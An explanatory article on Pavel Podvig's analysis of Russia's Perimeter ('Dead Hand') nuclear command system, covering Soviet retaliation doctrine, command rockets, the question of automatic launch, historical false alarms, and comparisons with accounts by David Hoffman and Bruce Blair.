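# Pavel Podvig on Perimeter, the Soviet and Russian "Dead Hand" nuclear command system

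## What Perimeter does and where it fits in Soviet plans for retaliation

Perimeter is a communication system for nuclear forces. The Soviet Union began work on it in the 1970s and brought it into service in the mid-1980s, and Russia still operates it. Its best-known part is a small group of command rockets, missiles that carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. If an attack destroyed the ordinary lines between the leadership and the missile forces, the command rockets would take off and broadcast the coded launch order as they flew over the country. Journalists and many analysts call Perimeter the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. The nickname is ambiguous because people also use it for a fully automatic system that a Soviet official was promoting in 1985, and for the whole Soviet arrangement for retaliating after the loss of the leadership.

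Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear arms, has argued since at least 2006 that Perimeter is not a doomsday machine. He edited *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference book that grew out of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and he runs a website of the same name. His view of Perimeter depends heavily on what he found in years of studying Soviet early-warning radars and satellites.

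### The fear of a decapitating strike

A decapitating strike is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry about one because it kept the authority to use nuclear weapons at the top. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter on command and control in Podvig's book, concedes that such a centralised system might fail to retaliate at all if the enemy destroyed the central command post and the top leadership.

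Geography also shortened the warning Soviet leaders could expect. Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) compares the warning times of Russia and the United States. American submarines can fire from waters close to Russia, and their missiles can reach Moscow in about 15 minutes or less. Russian radars stand near the targets they protect, so they detect warheads late in the flight. Confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor might come only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or as little as 10. In most scenarios the United States would have the same confirmation 20 to 25 minutes before impact. Podvig made these calculations for the Russia of the 2000s, but Soviet planners faced the same geography.

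A country can keep a retaliatory force credible under such conditions in two basic ways. The first, launch on warning, means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. This saves the country's own missiles from destruction, but leaders must decide within minutes, relying on radars and satellites. The second, retaliation after ride-out, means firing only after the enemy's warheads have exploded on the country's territory. This gives leaders time to be sure, but it works only if enough missiles survive, along with someone who can send the order and a channel to carry it, which is what Perimeter provides.

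### Did Moscow plan to ride out an attack?

In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig says that ride-out has been the primary mode of operation of the Soviet strategic forces since the early 1970s. This was a minority view when he first argued it, and may still be. He says almost all Western observers in the early 1980s considered launch on warning one of the main Soviet options, perhaps the main one.

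Part of Podvig's evidence is how the Soviet Union spent money on its missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s so bitter that participants remembered it as the "small civil war". They disagreed over whether to keep building missiles like those of the 1960s or pay for ones that could survive an attack. The 1960s missiles sat in silos that could withstand an overpressure of no more than 30 pounds per square inch, and were of little use except in a first strike. The leadership chose missiles with multiple warheads in hardened silos, and by 1979 builders had refurbished more than 800 of some 1,400 silos, though about 40 percent were still soft.

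The same article uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, to show that Soviet missiles of the period were less accurate than American intelligence believed. In tests, the improved missiles typically missed by 350 to 400 metres, against American estimates of 220 to 280. By 1991 the force could barely match the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. This is strong evidence against a Soviet plan for a disarming first strike. It does little to show whether the Soviets planned to ride out an attack or launch on warning, since a country can launch inaccurate missiles on warning as easily as accurate ones. The hardened silos are better evidence of a plan to ride out an attack, though a cautious planner might want them as insurance even while hoping to launch early.

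A country that plans to launch on warning needs to detect every attack, and Podvig pointed out in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) that the Soviet system could not. The plan that the military adopted after 1972 called for satellites, over-the-horizon radars to watch the United States, and a ring of radars around the Soviet periphery. The over-the-horizon radars failed for technical reasons. The ring, six sites with radars known in the West as Hen House, left gaps to the north and north-west. The satellites could detect launches from American soil but not from submarines at sea. Podvig concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the resulting system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches.

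In Podvig's reading, the Soviet military accepted these gaps because it did not expect to depend on the system. Officers assumed that a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days would come before any nuclear war, giving them time to disperse mobile missiles, send submarines to sea and move leaders into shelters. They also believed that enough weapons would survive a small attack to retaliate.

Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, annotated a copy of Podvig's book and corrected its terms. To Khromov, the Russian phrase *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, usually translated as "launch on warning", meant a launch after the first warheads have exploded but while the attack is still going on. Under this definition, the leadership would use the minutes before impact to prepare, but could give the order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

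The correction reversed the book's position. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* said that the main option in Soviet doctrine was a "counterstrike", or launch on warning, and that the Soviet Union started an extensive programme in the 1970s to make it possible. Podvig has since attributed the book's wording to the influence of American debates. In the 2006 article, he still wrote that Russia seemed to have the option of launch on warning in a crisis, though it could not rely on it in peacetime, and that the early-warning system's main purpose was almost certainly to support this option.

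Others give launch on warning a larger role. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, wrote in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) that both Russia and the United States still plan for it, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mostly on a retaliatory strike. Khromov's point about translation does not refute this, because Dvorkin describes a decision leaders could take before any warhead lands. But Dvorkin also sees the investment in mobile missiles and submarines as preparation for a guaranteed second strike, which is close to what Podvig says about silos.

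Interviews with former Soviet officials, which the Pentagon contractor BDM collected for a 1995 study, give mixed evidence on how far Soviet plans relied on retaliation. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) recount in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that political leaders of the late 1960s pressed the military to make retaliation possible, with harder silos, better warning and command missiles. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed even launch on warning. The defence leadership nonetheless emphasised launch on warning more in the years that followed, and kept pre-emption as an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

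The dispute affects how to interpret real alarms. In January 1995 Russian operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Russian leadership came within perhaps two minutes of the deadline for deciding whether to launch. If Podvig is right, there was no such deadline, because nobody would have fired before an explosion. The evidence supports his main point, that the Soviet Union built its forces to absorb an attack and still retaliate. There is less evidence on whether the leadership would always have waited. Perimeter's existence does not settle this, because a country that hoped to launch on warning would also want a channel that worked if the warning came too late.

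### From the first warning to the launch order

Almost everything in print about the chain of command comes from a few people. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book, notes that almost no information is available on the subject. It relies mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the command system. Agreement between Podvig and Blair on a technical point is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Still, the chapter has enough detail for a fairly full reconstruction of the chain of command.

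The first step is early warning, in which satellites detect launches, radars confirm them, and the early-warning centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff. Radar data alone can be enough, probably with stricter criteria and longer tracking. In a surprise attack the signal also activates Kazbek, a communications network that connects the supreme commander (formerly the Soviet leader, now the Russian president) with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Its portable terminal is the Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcase", which Ryabikhin (2019) describes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

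The supreme commander may now issue the preliminary command, which doesn't launch any missiles but connects the links of the command system so that a launch order and its codes can pass through them. Without it, the safeguards would probably block any launch order. The commander could also issue it earlier, before any sign of an attack, while bringing the forces to high alert in a crisis. The preliminary command lets a leader with ten minutes and uncertain radar data act without doing anything irreversible.

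The command posts then wait for the launch order. If the leader is alive and decides to strike, the General Staff's central command post sends the order down the chain with codes that authenticate it, specify the type of strike and release the weapons. In the Soviet system, the leader could give this order only after a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would have no such signal, so the supreme commander and the defence minister would have to tell the central command post to generate one manually. This design made it hard for a leader to start a nuclear war alone.

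Suppose instead that the order never comes because Moscow no longer exists. A reserve command post, a protected or airborne centre that can stand in for the main one, may then issue the launch order with its own codes, on three conditions:

- The equipment confirms that contact with the supreme commander has gone.
- A network of seismic and other detectors records nuclear explosions on national territory.
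- The supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand, probably together with the preliminary command.

Podvig's 2026 account is essentially the same, except that the preliminary command itself serves as the third condition. The reserve posts include aircraft and underground centres, such as Object 1335 in the Urals. Whether a person at such a post must still choose to give the order is a separate question, and the Dead Hand legend depends on the answer.

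In the last step, the command system sends the order by land lines, radio, satellites and relay aircraft at the same time, in the hope that at least one transmission gets through. Perimeter is one of these channels. Podvig disagrees with the popular account largely because he places the conditions for retaliation in the command system as a whole, with Perimeter's rockets transmitting the resulting order.

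### The command rockets

The original command rocket was a converted MR UR-100UTTH, a two-stage intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-17. The standard missile carried four nuclear warheads. Zak, in *MR-UR-100 missile*, gives the basic model's length as about 22.5 metres and its fuelled weight as 71 tonnes, and says engineers tested the Perimeter variant at Tyuratam, the range better known as Baikonur. Podvig's tabulation of the Kataev papers shows only six Perimeter missiles in the force in each year from 1984 to 1990.

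The most detailed technical history, an anonymous article on a military website called *System "Perimeter"*, is also the least trustworthy. *System "Perimeter"* dates the government decree to 30 August 1974 and names the developer as the Yuzhnoye Design Bureau, which had also designed the standard missile. It gives the command rocket the index 15A11 and its radio section the index 15B99. According to the article, the first successful flight, with a stand-in for the transmitter, took place on 26 December 1979, the developers finished work on the rocket in March 1982, and the system went on duty in January 1985. The last date fits the Kataev papers fairly well. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986 and describes the 15A11 as a version of the UR-100, an older missile that the Kataev papers list separately. He probably shortened "MR UR-100".

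The anonymous article also gives the peak altitude of that first flight as about 4,000 metres over a range of 4,500 kilometres, which is impossible for a ballistic missile. The altitude is more plausible if it was meant to be 4,000 kilometres. A rocket that climbs to that height stays up for roughly three-quarters of an hour and has a line of sight to the ground for more than 5,000 kilometres in every direction, enough to cover most of the Soviet Union. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* independently gives a broadcast time of 20 to 50 minutes, and Blair gives a flight time of 30 minutes.

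The command rockets must receive their own launch order while warheads are falling. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a buried low-frequency antenna near a radio bunker south of Moscow that would transmit the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, in SS-17 silos or on mobile launchers. The silo-based rocket needed no outside help to aim. According to *System "Perimeter"*, an automatic gyrocompass determined the rocket's heading while it was on duty and could keep that heading through a nuclear blast at the launcher.

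In flight, the rocket continuously repeats the launch order and authorisation codes. At first it sent them to missile silos. Podvig writes that later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. The signal may reach submarines and bombers indirectly, through relay stations.

A silo missile that received the signal would fire without its crew, a feature that has contributed much to Perimeter's reputation. The officers who launch silo missiles work in a regimental command post some distance away, and an attack that leaves a silo intact may still kill them or cut their cable. Engineers therefore connected the Perimeter receivers directly to the launch equipment, so that a surviving missile could launch even if everyone at the regiment was dead. Blair considered this the core of a doomsday machine and added that mobile missiles would fire in the same way. Podvig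 thinks it has very little to do with an automatic response, because the automation begins only after a command post has issued the launch order. He is right that the two are different, since a silo would fire by itself on any valid order, however that order originated, but the design does remove the last people who might have hesitated.

### The test of November 1984

The arrangement worked at least once, in an exercise on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart that day and at first saw nothing unusual. Blair later reconstructed the event from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. The General Staff began the exercise by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent the launch order to a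 command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, near the Volga. When that rocket came within radio range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, which left its silo and flew to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Accounts differ on the rocket that carried the transmitter. Blair identified it as an SS-20, a truck-mounted, solid-fuel missile of intermediate range. *System "Perimeter"* identifies it as the silo-based 15A11 and says it triggered the launch of an R-36M (SS-18) from Baikonur to Kamchatka. Either is technically possible, because the notes to Podvig's book list converted versions of both the SS-20 and the SS-17 among the early command rockets. Blair's version seems safer because he named a launch site and the kinds of sources he used, while the anonymous article gives no evidence and elsewhere mentions Kapustin Yar as a planned launch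 site for the command rocket. Both accounts agree that the test showed a rocket in flight could launch a missile from its silo.

### The American counterpart

The United States had a rocket system for the same purpose well before Perimeter. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System kept radio transmitters on missiles, for most of that time on a few Minutemen in Missouri, ready to broadcast orders to the nuclear forces if other links failed. The American signal went to crews, who would have carried out the launch procedures, whereas Perimeter could send the order straight to the launch equipment.

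According to Blair, American commanders also had authority to order a nuclear strike under conditions much like the Soviet ones, if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed that they were still in force.

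## How much of the decision is left to human beings

When people call Perimeter automatic, they may mean that missiles can fire without their crews, that the command rockets can take off without an operator, or that a machine decides whether a war has begun. Podvig accepts that a surviving silo missile would fire by itself on receiving a valid launch order. He denies that the Soviet Union ever let the command rockets take off without a human order, although he now says the command system could have worked that way. He thinks computers already do much of the work of deciding whether a war has begun, and this worries him more than anything about the rockets.

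### The abandoned stop order

Soviet designers at first planned for rockets that needed no operator. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a version of Perimeter that the supreme commander could activate after the first signs of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would take off and broadcast the launch order. Leaders could therefore act on an uncertain warning and cancel if it proved false, but the missiles would still launch if they died before they could cancel.

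In the automatic version of Perimeter, a cut cable would look the same as the death of the leadership, because either would end communication. The chapter mentions no requirement that this version detect nuclear explosions, so a false alarm followed by a communications failure might have been enough to start a war. According to the chapter, those who decided how to deploy Perimeter took into account that it might prove impossible to stop the process, and by all indications they never deployed the automatic version. Someone at the central command post or a reserve one has to order the rockets to launch.

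The chapter in Podvig's book does not quite rule out an automatic launch. It suggests that guaranteed launch may have been among the functions reserved for a superhardened command centre, apparently the one under Mount Yamantau in the southern Urals, though this is little more than a guess.

### The proposal of 1985

Podvig's best evidence that the automatic version was not in use is an internal Communist Party document from 1985, which he discussed in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). The writer, Oleg Belyakov, headed the Central Committee department responsible for the military industry. He had several complaints about the strategic forces, including that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He considered the proposal extremely important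 and added in parentheses that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary.

The parenthesis delighted Podvig. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but keeps it secret, so it cannot deter anyone. Belyakov had understood this problem, and Podvig presumes the notification would have discouraged the United States from attempting a decapitating strike.

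The document is good evidence that the Soviet forces were not in automatic mode in 1985, because an official would not complain about the neglect of a system that was already running. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, wrote that the system "has never operated in this mode", but a document from 1985 cannot establish that for later years. The exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, attributes to Podvig the more careful claim that no document shows that the Soviet Perimeter ever worked fully automatically.

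Even Belyakov's system would have needed a person to switch it on. Podvig thinks the leadership would have done so by issuing the preliminary command when a crisis began. Normally it would issue that command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack. People would therefore still have made a decision, but they would have made it before anyone had fired a weapon, and they might not have had another chance to decide.

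### Has Podvig changed his view?

In the comments under the 2006 post, a reader repeatedly suggested that Perimeter had an automatic response, citing Wikipedia. The reply was that Wikipedia was wrong and that Perimeter "did not and does not have" one. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) attributes this reply to Podvig and presents it as a view he has held ever since. But in September 2026 Podvig wrote that the command system's algorithm makes automatic operation possible "in principle", that the capability existed in the 1980s, and that the result is "not that far from" Kubrick's machine.

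Some of the difference comes from what the names refer to. In 2006 Podvig used "Dead Hand" for the automatic machine that Belyakov wanted. In 2026 he used it for the whole Soviet arrangement for retaliation, in which Perimeter's rockets are only one channel. The two statements are compatible if the rockets just carry an order, because Perimeter then has no automatic response of its own, even if a reserve command post could produce the order automatically.

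The distinction does not explain everything, though. Podvig's book describes the stop-order scheme as a version of Perimeter, with the automatic launch built into Perimeter's command post. The 2006 post says that the Soviet Union "never built" the automatic machine, whereas the 2026 article describes something that existed but did not operate in that mode. Podvig has not changed his view of how the Soviet Union ran the system, but he now concedes more about what it could do. The flat denial in the comments looks like an overstatement made in an exchange with a persistent reader, since the book had already allowed for a guaranteed launch at one site.

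Podvig sometimes writes "automated mode" when he means automatic mode, in which the launch order goes out with no further human act. This is confusing because in Russian military usage an automated system, unlike an automatic one, leaves the decision to a person, who makes it with the help of machines.

### General Khalin and the key

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, distinguishes between "automated" and "automatic" retaliation. He wrote in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper, that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both modes. According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. The Insider quotes a 2026 statement by Khalin that Object 1335, the reserve command post in the Urals, has the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

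Khalin is better placed to know than almost anyone else who has written about the system, but he is also a veteran praising his own project. In any case, he describes a capability and does not claim that anyone has switched it on.

Podvig does not dispute the claim. He replies that the capability is old, and that manual and automatic operation hardly differ at a reserve command post. If the post has to issue a launch order when certain conditions are met, he asks, "does it really matter how the key is turned?" An operator deep in a mountain may see a red light and turn the key, or the signal from the light may go straight to the key's circuitry.

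Khodorkovsky thinks it matters a lot, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Podvig's earlier writing partly supports him. In the 2025 paper, Podvig says that nobody outside the system knows how much autonomy the operators of a reserve post would have. He also argues that, because the system did not run in automatic mode, someone in the command structure would have had to assess the situation before a launch order went out, which is more than watching for a red light. Yarynich, the Soviet officer on whom much of the public account depends, also said that people in a protected command post would make the final decision.

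Still, it is hard to see what such an officer could check. He has lost contact with Moscow, and his instruments show nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the instruments are right, he will probably do what the circuitry would have done. But his doubts may be the only thing that prevents a war if the instruments are wrong, and Podvig's question about the key leaves out this possibility.

### Four cases

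How much people decide also depends on whether and when the leaders die, because no launch order can get through without the preliminary command.

If computers falsely report an American attack, the General Staff consults the country's leaders in a secure call. At worst they issue the preliminary command. No warheads arrive, so nobody orders a launch. A reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) asked whether a Soviet leader could have skipped the preliminary command and ordered a launch directly. Podvig answered that the leader could not, and did not have sole authority anyway.

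This protection is weaker than it sounds. According to the 2025 paper, the Soviet system technically allowed a launch based on warning data alone, so waiting for explosions seems to have been a rule for leaders that the system did not enforce. Russian doctrine has since loosened the rule, at least on paper. The 2020 version allows for nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. He does not explain how leaders would withdraw the preliminary command after a false alarm, or how long it would otherwise stay in force.

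The leaders have the most freedom if the attack is real and they survive it. After the preliminary command, the General Staff waits for explosions, and the leaders then choose whether to retaliate. Podvig, citing an interview with Khromov, says the leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, go unanswered on the assumption that it was an accident. The reserve posts have no authority to act alone while they can reach Moscow. But their equipment can detect only a loss of contact, so if every link failed while the leaders were alive, a reserve post might act as though they were dead.

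The Dead Hand legend comes from the case in which the leaders die after giving the preliminary command. They have already authorised retaliation, so a reserve post may issue the launch order itself once its instruments confirm the attack. An officer there would normally have some part in the decision, but in automatic mode nobody would. Podvig does not say how many explosions the system requires, which is a serious gap in his account. Living leaders could treat one explosion as an accident, but it is unclear whether anyone at a reserve post could.

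If the leaders die before giving the preliminary command, Perimeter does not retaliate automatically as a doomsday machine would. Nobody has enabled the equipment, so the surviving missiles stay in their silos, at least until someone else with the necessary authority takes over. A surprise attack that left Moscow ten minutes to respond might therefore have prevented retaliation. Podvig does not say who could take over, and he admits that there is no reliable information about who must take part in the leadership's call.

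Leaders could close this gap by issuing the preliminary command early in a crisis, as Belyakov's proposal seems to have intended. But the reserve posts would then be free to act for days or weeks. If they were in automatic mode, peace would depend on their detectors and communication links working properly throughout.

### Errors in the warning data

Podvig believes the more dangerous automation comes earlier, when people and computers assess the warning data and, in the Soviet and Russian case, when leaders decide on the preliminary command. As early as 2006, he wrote that a false alarm, or a mistake in interpreting warning data, could lead to an accidental launch.

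His most detailed example is the American false alarms of June 1980, which he reconstructed from declassified documents in a November 2023 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. At the time, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from all the early-warning sensors and sent its analysis to other command centres. One of these belonged to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June its display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

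NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the crews shut the engines down again. Then the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37, a separate display at the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a "threat assessment conference", one level below the call that would have included the president. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD later put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. It returned three days after the first alert, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

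The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent out a message with the number of incoming missiles, partly to check the circuits, and the chip inserted the digit 2 at random.

Podvig concludes from this that having a human being in the loop guarantees very little. Direct data from satellites and radars showed no attack, yet the operators still gave great weight to a screen full of random numbers. He sees no good reason to have called the threat assessment conference when everyone already believed the data were wrong. This criticism is fair, but the operators took only reversible steps, and NORAD repeatedly rejected the false data. The incident is good evidence that a checklist can lead people into an alert they do not believe in, but it does not show whether a checklist could lead them to launch.

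The best-known Soviet case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre for early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. A computer reported one American missile launch, then several more. According to Podvig, the alarm probably went automatically to the General Staff. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment but could see no launches in the satellite picture. Petrov also thought the United States would not attack without warning, or with so few missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. He reported a false alarm. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

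Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig praises his judgement but disagrees, in a 2022 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. There were at least three levels of command above Petrov, and the leadership could have done nothing more drastic than issue the preliminary command. Podvig calls it "certain" that someone would have recognised the error, but then admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm. In the 2025 paper he changed "certain" to "likely", which fits the evidence better. He also mentions that the satellites' designers took pride in having computers assess the signals instead of people, although that night Petrov correctly judged the computer's alarm to be false.

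People caused some of the other alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received an alarm about a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated the trajectory of an American missile, meant for calibration, as a real attack. Neither mistake started the retaliation procedure.

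The best evidence about obedience comes from an incident in the mid-1970s, before Perimeter existed. A technical fault sent an order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and only one, at a missile division, carried it out. The others recognised it as a mistake. In 2026 Podvig called this order an "erroneous preliminary command", but a footnote in his 2025 paper explains that it was an order to raise the alert level, and that Yarynich, who described the incident, used the term in a different sense. The order did not authorise anyone to retaliate. Even so, the incident counts against Podvig's remark about the key, because almost all of the officers who received this formally valid order decided not to follow it. But it was peacetime, when an order to prepare for war was plainly odd. An officer who had just recorded nuclear explosions would have less reason for doubt.

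Podvig's 2023 post was partly a response to proposals to keep artificial intelligence out of nuclear decisions. He wrote that he had not reviewed the literature, and he doubted that AI is fundamentally different from the other computers that process warning data. But he thought it could make an incident like that of June 1980 worse. If an AI system had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have resolved the question, because NORAD might not have known how the system had reached its assessment. He considered the assumptions behind the procedures more important. Officers who have learned to expect an attack at any minute will tend to take an alarm seriously, whatever kind of software produced it.

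## Podvig's account compared with David Hoffman's "The Dead Hand"

The American journalist David Hoffman tells nearly the same story as Podvig, but calls the resulting system a doomsday machine. Hoffman covered the Reagan White House for the *Washington Post* and later spent six years as its Moscow bureau chief. *The Dead Hand* (2009), which won a Pulitzer Prize, is a history of how the Cold War arms race ended. It draws on Kremlin documents, memoirs and interviews in both countries. The book makes extensive use of Vitalii Kataev's papers (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), which Podvig also used. But Hoffman relied heavily on one man for his account of how Perimeter worked.

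### Valery Yarynich

Yarynich spent his career in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. In *On the brink of the abyss in the Urals* (2012), he recalled being ordered on 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, to a division whose intercontinental missiles had only recently gone on duty. Hoffman described his later work in an obituary essay in West Hawaii Today (2012). In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out through the mountain while construction crews blasted the rock around him. He showed that the radio would work, so commanders might be able to direct a nuclear war from there. The next year he moved to Perimeter, which had stalled on technical problems, and helped finish it.

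In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously described the system to Bruce Blair, who made it public in October 1993. Yarynich published much more in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), published by Blair's organisation. Hoffman said in *Putin's Dead Hand*, a 2015 Arms Control Wonk podcast, that nobody paid attention to the book and that some people in the US government wondered whether Yarynich was genuine. Yarynich died in December 2012.

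Hoffman and Yarynich were close friends, so Hoffman's account is no more independent of Blair's and Podvig's than theirs are of each other. But Yarynich is a fairly believable witness on the human role. He feared an accidental launch and campaigned to take missiles off alert. Describing Perimeter as a machine beyond anyone's control would have helped his case, but he insisted that people would make the final decision. However, he had helped build the system and may have overestimated its safeguards.

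Hoffman also asked people outside this circle, at the CIA, what they had known. They said they had tracked the command rockets in flight and watched the construction of some command posts, but had not worked out what the rockets were for. Their account confirms that the hardware existed, but not the procedures for using it.

The Soviet officials BDM interviewed did describe the procedures, but their accounts conflict. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff also said the military had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous.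 Kataev said the system was definitely in operation but needed people to activate it. His answer is ambiguous, since a system that people switch on by hand may still run automatically afterwards.

### Three officers in a concrete globe

Hoffman's account begins with a Soviet proposal for a system that would retaliate without human involvement. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, quotes the book's description: "Computers would memorise the early warning and nuclear attack data" and then order the retaliation. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book says the idea arose because Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. The Soviet leadership decided against the proposal. Hoffman thinks they found it too risky to trust computers with the decision, though he has since said the computers may have been too primitive.

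Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) about the system the Soviets built instead. Soviet leaders feared that Pershing II missiles from West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. A leader who received a warning could turn on Perimeter, which passed the decision to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. The officers had a checklist of the same three conditions that Podvig gives: prior authorisation, loss of contact and signs of nuclear explosions. If all three held, they could launch the command rockets.

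Hoffman's explanation of the motive needs a small correction. Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s, so the original fear of a decapitating strike must have come from something earlier than the threats he stresses, perhaps the American submarines. He points to the Pershings and to a directive that President Carter signed in 1980, which made the Soviet leadership a target and which American officials leaked so that Moscow would know. He also found that the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission held about twenty meetings on the Pershings in the third quarter of 1983. This is good evidence of what worried the leadership as Perimeter neared completion.

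Podvig and Hoffman also agree on the main gap in the system. Hoffman said in the podcast that leaders caught completely by surprise would not have had time to turn the system on. He had also heard, but could not confirm, that an interlock connected the three nuclear briefcases, so that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff could do nothing if the supreme commander failed to respond. If so, a leader's sudden death might have paralysed the whole chain of command until someone took over.

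Some people told Hoffman that the officers would have launched because their training had made them automatons, but Yarynich thought they would have had real doubts, as Petrov did in 1983. The commanders' reported worry about pangs of conscience supports Yarynich, because nobody would propose a computer to replace officers who were certain to obey. That worry also counts against Podvig's remark about the key.

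### The same system under different names

Podvig and Hoffman differ most in terminology, and neither has been consistent. Speaking to Daily Kos in 2009, Hoffman used "Dead Hand" for the automatic system that was never built, as Podvig had on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2006. By 2012 Hoffman was writing that Perimeter itself was "known informally as the Dead Hand", and Podvig later used the name more broadly too.

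Hoffman and Podvig use "doomsday machine" for different systems. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of the book on his website, Hoffman says that the doomsday machine "was really built and it still exists", meaning the system with three officers in a bunker. Podvig says the Soviet Union never built one, but he means a system with nobody in it, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

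Hoffman also defines Perimeter more broadly, including the bunker, the officers and the sensors, whereas Podvig usually means only the rockets. In Podvig's version, several command posts could order retaliation, which would make it harder for an attacker to prevent, but a mistaken order could also start in more places. The difference is smaller than it seems, because *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes Perimeter as having its own command post, and Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich mentions several bunkers.

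The automatic mode is the only point on which Podvig and Hoffman may really disagree. Both say that the Soviet Union considered automatic operation and rejected it. In Hoffman's account, the Soviets built officers into the design as a "human firewall" because they had abandoned the computer. Podvig now says that the command system could have worked automatically in the 1980s. If so, using officers was a choice about how to run the system, and a later leadership could reverse it. The 1985 document is some evidence against Hoffman's version, because it shows a senior official still promoting full automation in the year Perimeter went on duty. It does not show whether the equipment for full automation already existed.

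Nothing Hoffman says about Podvig suggests a quarrel between them. He used Podvig's work to reassess the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and concluded that the rocket could have looked threatening for perhaps a minute and a half and was probably heading safely away before President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase. Hoffman also says that Russian agents seized Podvig's copies of his own book and loaded them onto a truck, and that one agent then came back with a copy and asked Podvig to sign it.

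### Blair's two descriptions

Blair's 1993 article describes a smaller human role than either of these accounts does. According to Blair, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the missiles' unlock codes and allowed the station to act on its own. Electronic devices there would detect a break in communications and nuclear explosions. The apparatus would then assemble the launch order and transmit it to the command rockets. A small team had to be present, but only for "certain mechanical procedures".

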